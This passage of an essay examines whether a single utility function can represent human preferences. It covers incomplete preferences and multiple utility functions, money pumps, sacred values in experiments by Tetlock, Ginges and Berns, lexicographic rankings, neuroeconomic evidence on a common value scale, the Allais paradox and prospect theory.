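A utility function can mostly reproduce people's choices involving small sums of money and gift cards. These experiments didn't test choices like the one between a country and a mother. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that more complicated options would produce more "don't know" answers, which seems likely but is still a guess for choices between careers.

### Many utility functions for one person

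If some preferences are incomplete, economists don't have to throw the theory away. In 1962 Robert Aumann proposed dropping completeness and keeping versions of the other axioms, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the idea further. They replace the single utility function with a set of them, U. In the form Nielsen and Rigotti give,

A is at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U

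If A has higher expected utility under some functions in the set and B does under others, the person can't rank A and B. If the set contains only one function, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the violinist cares about pay and music, each scored from 0 to 1, and her weight on pay is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, with the rest on music. The orchestra scores 0.3 for pay and 0.9 for music, while the law job scores 0.8 for pay and 0.2 for music. A raise lifts the law job's pay score to 0.85. In another version of the law job, the pay score stays at 0.8 but she has enough free evenings for a string quartet, which raises the music score to 0.6.

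| | Total if pay has weight 0.4 | Total if pay has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Law | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Law with a raise | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Law with free evenings | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The raise improves the law job on every function, so she prefers it to the original offer. But the functions still disagree about the orchestra, and she stays torn, as the small-improvement argument says she should. The free evenings settle it, because every function then puts law ahead. (The totals change steadily with the weight, so it is enough to check the two ends.)

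The set also makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose the violinist is also offered a teaching job that scores 0.5 for both pay and music, and so totals 0.5 whatever the weight. She can't rank it against the orchestra or law. But a coin toss between the orchestra and law has an expected utility of (0.66 + 0.44)/2 = 0.55 at one end of the range, (0.42 + 0.68)/2 = 0.55 at the other, and 0.55 everywhere in between. She should therefore prefer the toss to the teaching job, even though she doesn't prefer either of the toss's outcomes to teaching. Some people would refuse that toss, and a set of this kind can't represent their preferences.

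This simple version also doesn't explain why people in the word-of-the-day experiment found distant gambles harder to compare than close ones. With fixed weights, a violinist who can't compare a large salary with a life in music can't compare a hundredth of each either, because the functions disagree in the same proportion. In practice, small trades seem easier.

Strictly speaking, using a set of functions instead of one contradicts the sufficiency claim, since the claim includes completeness. But a defender would lose fairly little by accepting the set. It has no more to do with types of value than the single function did, and it reproduces both the violinist's preferences and the gaps in them.

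The set of functions can't be used to predict which job the violinist will take. Spizzirri raises a similar difficulty for computer systems that keep several objectives separate. To act, such a system has to weight the objectives, pick arbitrarily or ask a human being. The objection is weaker against describing people this way, because people do all three. The violinist may toss a coin or ring her sister. To predict her choice, an observer has to know which she will do, and the set of functions doesn't contain that information.

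She may also think it over and change the set. Wang agrees with Chang that people who have no preference can form one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) describes a different process, in which people draw finer distinctions among their options. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. The violinist might similarly realize that what she wants from music is to play with friends, which the quartet would let her do. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, someone who is unsure what such reflection will reveal should expect to gain from it. Their theorem doesn't predict what she will discover, which depends on what she cares about and why.

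### Trading down through the gap

The usual argument that incomplete preferences are irrational is a money pump, like the one that cost the man with three coats three dollars. Suppose the violinist has accepted the law job with the raise. Someone offers to swap it for the orchestra, and since she doesn't prefer either, she may agree. She is then offered the original law job, without the raise, in place of the orchestra. Again she has no preference, so she may agree and end up at the same law firm on $500 a year less. The man with the coats made every trade because he preferred what he was getting, whereas the violinist just has no reason to refuse.

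The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can protect herself by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. After she gives up the better-paid law job, she refuses the original one and stays in the orchestra. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because she had none between the orchestra and the original law job.

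It does make her choices depend on her past. Another violinist who faces the same two jobs, but never had the better-paid offer, may take the one she must refuse. Decision theorists who think a rational person considers only what can still happen will object to this. It is less of a problem for describing how people choose, since they remember the offers they turned down, but an observer then has to know about those offers too.

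Thornley's argument seems stronger, but both sides are arguing about what it is rational to prefer. If the money pump argument worked, it would show that the violinist would be safer with complete preferences, but people don't always have the preferences that would protect them. Money pumps could explain why real preferences were complete only if people regularly lost money this way and learned from it, and few people are repeatedly offered an old job back. Thornley's policy shows that someone with incomplete preferences can choose sensibly, but not that such people exist.

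The nearest thing to evidence comes from Nielsen and Rigotti, who counted how often people violated transitivity, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. When participants had to pick a gamble every time, 4.0 percent of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of the clear preferences they gave when they were free not to choose. So forcing people to choose produces some of the inconsistency that a money pump would exploit. But gaps in their preferences account for only a little of it. Of the forced choices that violated transitivity, 29 percent involved a pair that the person had earlier called equal or been unable to rank, compared with 22 percent of the forced choices that didn't violate it.

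## Values that people refuse to trade

Unlike the violinist, who can't rank her two jobs, a man who would never sell his vote can rank his options, because he puts keeping it above any sum of money. The thesis *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes people with such values as unwilling, rather than unable, to make trade-offs. Their preferences may well be complete, but they seem to violate the continuity axiom, since they deny that any gain could make up for losing what they value.

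A *sacred value* is one that its holder says nobody may trade for money or other ordinary goods. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use the term "protected values" for much the same thing and propose that they come from rules about actions. People who hold them care about their own part in a transaction, not just its consequences. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who want to protect forests and say they shouldn't buy stock in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anyone else's behavior.

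### Outrage at a trade

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports a study from the early 1990s of 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food, a house or legal services, and nine *taboo trade-offs*, which were purchases that American law forbids or restricts, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On an index built from seven-point scales, moral outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trade-offs and 2.68 for the ordinary purchases. The libertarians hardly minded either kind, although there were only 12 of them. Which trades people consider taboo evidently depends on the group they belong to.

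Merely thinking about such trades made liberals and conservatives more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights. They rated their willingness at about 5.6 out of 7 if they had already read the list of trades, and at about 4.4 if they had not. Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*.

In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Readers were angriest when he chose the equipment and salaries. But even when he saved the boy, outrage averaged 3.43 if he had thought about it for a long time and only 1.51 if he had decided at once. When Robert instead had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, readers thought more highly of him if he took a long time to decide.

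Johnny lives whether Robert decides quickly or slowly, so a utility function based only on lives and money can't explain why readers are more outraged when he decides slowly. We could add the time spent deciding to the description of the outcome, but we would still need to know what readers hold sacred to predict how that time affects their judgment. They think worse of Robert for deliberating at length when he weighs a life against money, but better of him when he weighs one life against another.

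These are judgments about somebody else's decision, and a reader can express outrage without giving anything up. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's actual choices may contradict what they say about sacred values.

### Offers that money makes worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put similar questions to people with far more at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the proposed compromises over land, Jerusalem, the refugees' right of return and recognition of the other side's claims. Ginges and colleagues use the term *moral absolutists* for those who also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify giving way. These absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers and 54 percent of the students.

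Each participant judged one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set given to settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of Judea and Samaria, the Israeli name for the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third left out the money but had the Palestinians give up their right of return, which is sacred to them.

Adding money to the deal made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence, but had the opposite effect on people who merely had a strong preference against the deal. Among the absolutists, a concession by the other side cut the settlers' odds of strongly supporting violence by about three-quarters and nearly halved the refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. These concessions didn't make people think the deal was more likely to work, so confidence in the deal doesn't seem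 to explain the change.

This is good evidence that sacred values work differently, but not that they have infinite weight. If a settler ranked deals by land first and money second, the extra billion wouldn't persuade him to accept, but he would still think the paid deal slightly better than the unpaid one. Instead, he thinks it is worse. A more natural explanation is that the money turns a painful concession into a sale. A utility function can represent this by treating "giving up land" and "selling land" as different outcomes, just as it treated the last apple differently from one of two. But the observer first has to know that the land is sacred to this settler, since the money improves the deal for his neighbor, who is less absolute about the land.

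In a summary for the Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports the same effect among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Israelis and Palestinians. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of the same line of research, still warns that material incentives could backfire. But both reports come from the original research program, and the evidence would be more convincing if an independent team repeated the experiment.

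*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports more hopeful results from a different kind of survey, in which representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Ginges and colleagues had treated a similar recognition as a taboo concession for Palestinian students. The two findings are compatible, because a group can favor a deal overall while many of its members would never accept it. They also suggest that practical benefits need not offend people the way payments do.

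### Selling a belief for up to $100

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money to disown their values. They showed 43 adults, 32 of them in a brain scanner, 62 pairs of opposite statements. Some were trivial, such as preferring Coke or Pepsi, and others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. After choosing one statement from each pair, participants could name a price from $1 to $100 for their choice or refuse to sell it. Two ten-sided dice then set the offer. If the offer was higher than the price, the participant sold the statement and had to sign a document containing its opposite. Berns and colleagues counted the statements that participants refused to sell as sacred.

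On average, participants offered to sell 58.6 percent of their answers, though one offered only 8.1 percent and others offered all of them. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal to sell. When participants chose again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer on 96.4 percent of the sacred items. They said they had chosen based on right and wrong for 73.2 percent of the sacred items, compared with 27.8 percent of the others.

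But a refusal in this auction cost very little. Each participant's pay was the average over all items, so selling one statement for the full $100 added only 100/62, or about $1.60. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that the sums were low but argue that a higher limit would have changed little, because fewer prices fell near the top of the range. Still, someone who turns down $1.60 might accept $10,000. On the other hand, signing committed nobody to anything, which may be why people sold more answers than they had said they would give up for life.

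The scans showed that two brain areas were more active when people merely read statements about values they later refused to sell. One was the left temporoparietal junction, which had also been more active during choices that people later attributed to right and wrong. The other was a part of the left prefrontal cortex that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules and not as utilities.

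That conclusion is about explanation, and the evidence for it is at best suggestive. A brain region can have many functions, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is consulting a rule. The orbitofrontal cortex was more active in choices that people attributed to costs and benefits, but its activity didn't differ between sacred and ordinary items. In later scans, reported in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of an al-Qaeda associate showed less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the area linked to rules, when the value was sacred. These results don't directly conflict with the earlier ones, because the supporters were rating their willingness to fight and die rather than only reading. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that such findings come from people whom researchers selected for their extreme views.

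### Taboo first, flavor second

Suppose that a person really does treat a taboo as absolute. Take the Muslim man with the strawberry sweet, and suppose he ranks sweets first by whether they contain pork and then by flavor, which he scores from 0 to 1. Such a ranking is *lexicographic*, like Dreier's ranking of promises above wellbeing. If he knows what is in every sweet, one utility function represents his preferences perfectly:

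u = 2k + f

Here f is the flavor, and k is 1 if he keeps the taboo and 0 if he breaks it. Every permitted sweet scores at least 2, and every forbidden one scores at most 1. A dull permitted sweet with a flavor of 0.3 scores 2.3, while a delicious sweet made with pork gelatin, with a flavor of 0.9, scores 0.9. Even if flavor had no upper limit, replacing f with f/(1 + f) would keep the flavors in order and below 1. So a single utility function can represent an absolute taboo, as long as nothing is uncertain.

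Now suppose an unlabeled sweet has a flavor of 0.9 and a chance p of containing pork. Its expected utility is

2(1 − p) + 0.9 = 2.9 − 2p

This is more than 2.3 whenever p is below 0.3. The function that reproduced every choice among labeled sweets therefore predicts that he will accept a 29 percent chance of eating pork for a better taste, which is absurd.

A larger weight on the taboo lowers the risk he should accept. If we replace the 2 with a weight w, he should accept the unlabeled sweet whenever p is below 0.6/w. With a weight of 600, he accepts risks below 1 in 1,000, and with 600,000, below 1 in a million. If he would refuse at *any* risk above zero, no finite weight is large enough and his preferences violate continuity. An infinite weight fails too, as it did for the absolute ban on breaking promises.

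### Sacred values that come in degrees

In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that, even when there is no risk, no utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking in which the more important value varies continuously.

Suppose a settler ranks peace deals first by x, the share of the land his people keep, and then by whether they also receive $1 billion. He isn't offended by the money, but he would give it up for any extra land, however little. If a utility function represented this ranking, for every x it would give the deal with the money a higher number than the deal without it, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different shares couldn't overlap, because less land with the money is always worse than more land without it.

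Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. If a utility function represented the settler's ranking, we could therefore pair each possible share of land with a different fraction. This is impossible because there are provably more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, since an endless list can include every fraction but not every number between 0 and 1. So no utility function can represent the settler's ranking.

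This result has limited importance for real people because nobody can distinguish infinitely many amounts of land. If the settler measures land to the nearest square meter, we can count 2 for each square meter and 1 for the money, and a single utility function can again represent the settler's preferences. The problem of risk is more serious, because people face small chances of losing what they hold sacred.

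### Lists of utilities

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and kept the rest of expected utility theory. Each option then gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. Earlier numbers have lexical priority, which means later ones matter only when the earlier ones are tied.

For the man choosing a sweet, the list could be (chance of keeping the taboo, expected flavor). The dull permitted sweet is (1, 0.3). If the unlabeled sweet has a one-in-a-million chance of containing pork, it is (0.999999, 0.9). He should choose the dull one, because 1 is greater than 0.999999. The numbers are still averages weighted by probability, and his preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

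In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) combine such lists with the sets of utility functions that represented the violinist's preferences. They imagine someone who finds fame and love infinitely more valuable than money but can't always compare fame with love. Several lists represent her preferences, and she prefers one option to another only when the lists agree. Sets of such lists can represent any transitive preferences that satisfy independence, even if they are incomplete or discontinuous.

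Two sacred values can also share first place on a list. Robert could then weigh one boy's life against another's while refusing to weigh either against money, and a settler could consider giving up something sacred if the other side did the same. So people who trade one sacred value for another may still give both infinite weight compared with money.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could accept these lists and give up only the single number. But a strict list predicts people's choices poorly. Nearly every meal from a shared kitchen carries some tiny chance of contamination. A man who followed his list would always choose the dish with the lowest chance, and flavor would matter only when two dishes were equally safe. Yet people who keep dietary laws often choose their dinner by taste. Baron and Leshner make a similar point about public policy, where a value with infinite utility would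 override all the others, although nobody can spend everything on forests or on saving lives. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Leshner suspected that people call a value absolute because they haven't thought of the exceptions. They read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as cutting down every tree in an old-growth forest. In 57 percent of their answers, the students said that no benefits could justify the act. When asked to imagine benefits that would, they could do so in about half of these cases, but they changed only about 10 percent of their refusals.

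A later experiment included a comparison group. Refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent on questions where people had tried to think of exceptions, and stayed at about 47 percent on the other questions. This suggests that some refusals are hasty generalizations, though most remained.

Baron and Leshner ran the most direct test of continuity, using small risks. They asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. One possible benefit was halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and one possible harm was the extinction of a wild plant. Baron and Leshner varied the chances of both. They counted people as expressing a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which people approved the wheat anyway.

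| Chance of harm | Benefit certain | 10 percent chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 1 |

These approvals contradict the same people's statements that they would accept no harm at all. But Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" is too sweeping, because people withheld approval in 57 percent of cases even when the risk was lowest and the benefit was certain. Those cases are consistent with people giving a value infinite weight, although they don't prove it.

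In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people grew less willing to accept a harm as the number of instances rose from 1 to 125, whether or not they called the value protected. Yet people with protected values often say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. If they meant this, the value could only be kept or broken, and Debreu's problem wouldn't arise. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) reproduced this insensitivity to amounts with one way of measuring preferences but not with another.

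Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that some people will sacrifice a protected value more readily to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain. If the value had infinite weight compared with both, they should not sacrifice it for either.

The way a trade-off is presented can also weaken people's refusal to make it. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could say that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* proposes reframing as a way to make progress in conflicts over such values. But people can accept a reframed trade-off without putting a price on the original value. If Robert's listeners now think he is weighing lives against lives, they can accept his decision and still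 refuse to trade a life for money.

People with sacred values are sometimes harder to sway. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people choices about the environment and described the same results as either gains or losses. The wording strongly influenced people with few protected values but didn't affect people with strong ones. In this respect, the people with strong protected values behaved more as expected utility theory requires, since a mere change of wording shouldn't reverse a choice.

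All of these experiments used hypothetical questions. Baron and Leshner stress that their results concern the values people endorse on reflection, not how they behave. Someone who sincerely wants to protect endangered species may still buy products that harm them and feel guilty afterward. Like the dieter who eats the cake, she has values that her choices alone don't reveal.

### Infinite weights and large ones

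Refusals alone cannot prove that a value has infinite weight. If the man turns down a better sweet because of a one-in-ten-million chance of pork, his taboo must have a weight of at least 0.6 × 10 million, or 6 million, but he might still accept a smaller risk. If he knowingly takes any chance of eating pork for the sake of flavor, the weight seems to be finite.

However, he may be treating the tiny chance as zero, a possibility Baron and Leshner raise. An experimenter can distinguish this from a large but finite weight by changing the size of the gain. The table gives the risks he would accept in each case.

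| | Flavor gain of 0.3 | Flavor gain of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite weight | None | None |
| Weight of 600,000 | Below 1 in 2 million | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

With a finite weight, doubling the gain doubles the risk he will accept. If he instead ignores small risks, the most risk he will accept stays the same whatever the gain.

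The wheat experiment is a rough version of this test. At a one-in-ten-million chance of harm, approval fell from 43 to 13 percent when the benefit went from certain to 10 percent likely. People who treated the harm as impossible should still have wanted the smaller chance of the benefit. So at least some people seem to have weighed the harm against the benefit, although some may have thought that an unlikely benefit wasn't worth the trouble.

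Jewish dietary law has a rule that works more like a fixed limit than the finite weight it resembles. If a little forbidden food falls by accident into a pot containing at least sixty times as much permitted food, people may generally eat the result. The rule concerns amounts, not probabilities, and it doesn't allow a cook to add the forbidden food on purpose. The limit is the same however good the stew tastes. The law doesn't count eating from the pot as breaking the taboo, so someone who does so isn't trading the taboo for flavor. The law is stricter about leavened bread during Passover, when even a crumb can make the whole pot forbidden.

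A fixed limit on *risk* would also violate expected utility theory. Suppose the man ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000 and refuses every larger one. He will accept a thousand sweets one at a time if each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing pork. Together they carry a risk of about 0.5 percent, so he would refuse them if someone offered him all thousand at once. Neither a large nor an infinite weight on avoiding pork would lead to both decisions.

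Berns and colleagues' auction could test these possibilities with real money. Participants could sell a small chance of having to sign the opposite of a statement, instead of selling the statement outright. Someone with a finite weight should ask for roughly a tenth as much for a 1 in 10,000 chance as for a 1 in 1,000 chance, whereas someone with an infinite weight should refuse to sell either chance at any price.

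## Whether choices and brain activity show one scale of value

People who keep taboos still have to choose what to eat, and an animal has to choose between feeding, hiding from a predator and looking for a mate. Because the animal can't do all three at once, it has to compare them somehow. According to the *common-currency hypothesis*, it places every option on a single internal scale of value and chooses the highest. If human brains work this way, a utility function might explain people's choices, not just reproduce them, because its numbers would correspond to something in the brain.

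### Food, money and faces

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls the main theoretical argument for this hypothesis the "How else?" argument. Without a common scale, a brain would need some other way to store the trade-offs between unlike goods and to revise them with experience. If it stored an exchange rate for every pair, 20 goods would require 190 rates, and 19 of them would have to change if one food stopped being nourishing. With a common scale, the brain would need only 20 values and would have to change only one.

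Most of the evidence in humans comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which Chib and colleagues found that a single region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the middle of the forehead, tracked the value people placed on money, trinkets and snacks. In 2012 the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled studies of this part of the brain and found that several kinds of reward activated overlapping regions.

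*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined whole-brain results from 206 studies, which had 3,857 participants in total. Activity mostly rose with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and in the front of the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain. This happened both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for basic rewards as well as money. In other areas, including the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others. Bartra and colleagues suggest that these areas may respond to anything important, so they would react strongly to either winning or losing $100.

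Other reviews broadly agree. *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (2013), which covers 87 studies and 1,452 people, reports that money, food and erotic rewards engaged a common brain network. In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) used only studies in which people bid for goods in an auction, because they worried that mixing very different tasks could distort maps of brain activity. A conference abstract of the analysis lists 24 studies with 731 participants and again reports activity in the ventral striatum, along with parts of the right prefrontal cortex.

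These reviews show that different kinds of goods activate the same brain regions, but not that the brain measures them on the same scale. Bartra and colleagues treated each reported peak of activity as covering everything within 10 millimeters, and separate neurons for food and money could easily lie that close together. The rewards were also things like cash, drinks, pictures and social feedback, so the studies can't show whether people value religious duties on the same scale.

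### Choosing without a stored value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that activity in many neurons rises and falls with value, but doubt that the brain normally uses a common scale to choose. Part of their evidence is an early experiment in monkeys, in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when the alternative was the worse reward C. If those neurons measured B's value on a common scale, their response to B wouldn't depend on the alternative. Some later studies found steadier responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence shows neural activity reflecting the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared.

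Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

They also describe how an animal could choose well without storing the value of each option. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat any action that turns out better than expected. It may end up always pulling the third lever, so that its tendencies to pull the four levers are 0, 0, 1 and 0. No one could work out from these tendencies that the second lever delivers more juice than the first, or that the fourth delivers as much as the third.

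People sometimes behave as if they learn this way. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the one from the second pair, although it sometimes punished them and the other sometimes rewarded them. They seem to have learned which option to pick in each pair rather than how much each option was worth.

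Sripada replies that this kind of learning still needs a common scale. If finding food and escaping danger can both strengthen a habit, some signal has to measure how much better than expected each result was. The animal then uses the scale while learning, even if it doesn't use it when choosing. Sripada makes a similar point about mental shortcuts. He concedes that people who use one aren't choosing directly by value, but argues that they learn which shortcuts to use from how well each has worked.

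The reply is plausible, but it gives up much of what would support the sufficiency claim. An observer can't use a signal that shaped the working mother's habits years ago to work out how much pay she would now accept to give up a free Sunday. Such models of learning also assume a fixed list of rewards and a weight for each, so they don't explain what Miller wants to understand, namely why eating pork counts so heavily against a meal for one man and not for his neighbor.

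Experiments that interfere with the brain haven't settled the matter. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as evidence that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that shutting down part of this area did not affect choices, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or silencing the area as conflicting. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They discuss the alternative view that it represents the structure of a task or environment.

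We have to look at people's choices to find out whether they fit expected utility theory, because neither account of the brain would settle it. If Hayden and Niv are right, people could still choose as if they were maximizing utility. The economist Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry whether or not he has. And the brain mechanism Sripada defends can, on his own account, produce choices that violate the theory's axioms.

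### One hundred lottery tickets

The best-known violation of the independence axiom appears in two choices between gambles that Allais devised to challenge it. A person will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. They first choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
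| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk a certain $1 million, and then D, because a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without that column, the two choices are identical. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

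The same contradiction appears in the utilities. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utility of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

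0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so no utility function over these prizes can reproduce both choices.

A defender of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes, as Broome did with the last apple. Winning nothing under B means having given up a guaranteed $1 million, which may feel much worse than winning nothing under D. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 1.5, and nothing is worth 0 under C or D but −5 under B. Then B is worth 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.99, slightly less than A, while D is worth 0.15 and C only 0.11. These values fit both choices, and regret may be the right explanation for people who would feel it, but an observer has to find out who those people are.

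People could also make both choices without giving any gamble an overall value. Hayden and Niv mention the *priority heuristic*, a shortcut in which a person compares gambles on one feature at a time and chooses by the first large difference. The person starts with the worst possible result, and takes A because it guarantees $1 million while B may pay nothing. C and D may both pay nothing, and the chances of that are 89 and 90 percent, too close to matter. The person then compares the largest prizes and takes D.

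Every prize in the problem is money, so the contradiction can't come from a clash between different types of value. The problem is serious for expected utility theory, but Miller would need a different kind of evidence.

### Prospect theory in 19 countries

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory* to account for violations like this one. In their theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also replace each probability with a *decision weight*, which is typically too high for small chances and too low for large ones. For simple gambles,

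V(A) = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)v(xₙ)

where v is the value of a gain or loss and w turns a probability into a weight.

One scale of value is enough to reproduce the Allais choices if people distort probabilities. Suppose, as before, that $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 1.5, and that winning nothing is always worth 0. Suppose also that a person gives a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.18, an 11 percent chance 0.19, an 89 percent chance 0.70 and certainty 1. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.70 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.97, while C is worth 0.19 and D is worth 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.27. The person chooses A and D, and a million dollars has the same value throughout.

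In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries. When they combined the countries, 94 percent of the original results for individual questions held up. So did 12 of 13 comparisons between questions, which test whether people's choices conflict with expected utility theory. Within single countries, 81 percent of the results for individual questions held up. However, 77 percent of the effects were weaker than in 1979.

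The *reflection effect*, in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, was the least reliable of the six effects. It appeared in 73 percent of the tests across countries, while the other five appeared in every country.

Ruggeri and colleagues also found that expected utility theory could account for about 44 percent of choices and prospect theory for 91 percent. The comparison favors prospect theory, because any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had also picked the questions to expose expected utility theory's failures, so 44 percent is not an estimate of how often the theory works in ordinary life. People differed in how many of their choices fit prospect theory but not expected utility, and the most common number was five.

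A much broader set of gambles gives a better idea of how well the theories predict. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected online choices for roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to find the most accurate version of each theory, then tested the results on pairs that the networks hadn't seen. Prospect theory predicted better than expected utility theory. The best models let the way people treat payoffs and probabilities vary from one pair of gambles to another. So even for money alone, one fixed utility function leaves out information that improves prediction. That information concerns how people respond to a particular choice, not what type of value is at stake.

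### Purchases that contradict each other

People could violate expected utility theory and still maximize some less demanding utility function. Economists can test this more general idea by looking for purchases that contradict each other.

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys two apples and four oranges. She could have bought four apples and two oranges for $8, so she seems to prefer the bundle with more oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends her $10 on four apples and two oranges, although Monday's bundle now costs only $8. If she always prefers having more fruit, no single utility function can explain both purchases, because on each day she turned down the other bundle plus $2 worth of extra fruit.

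In the 1960s the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's purchases contain no contradictions of this sort, direct or through a chain of other purchases, some utility function fits them all. He also suggested measuring how serious the contradictions are by how far we would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove them. A consistent person scores 1. The shopper scores 0.8, because her contradiction disappears if we count only the bundles that cost less than $8 as ones she turned down.

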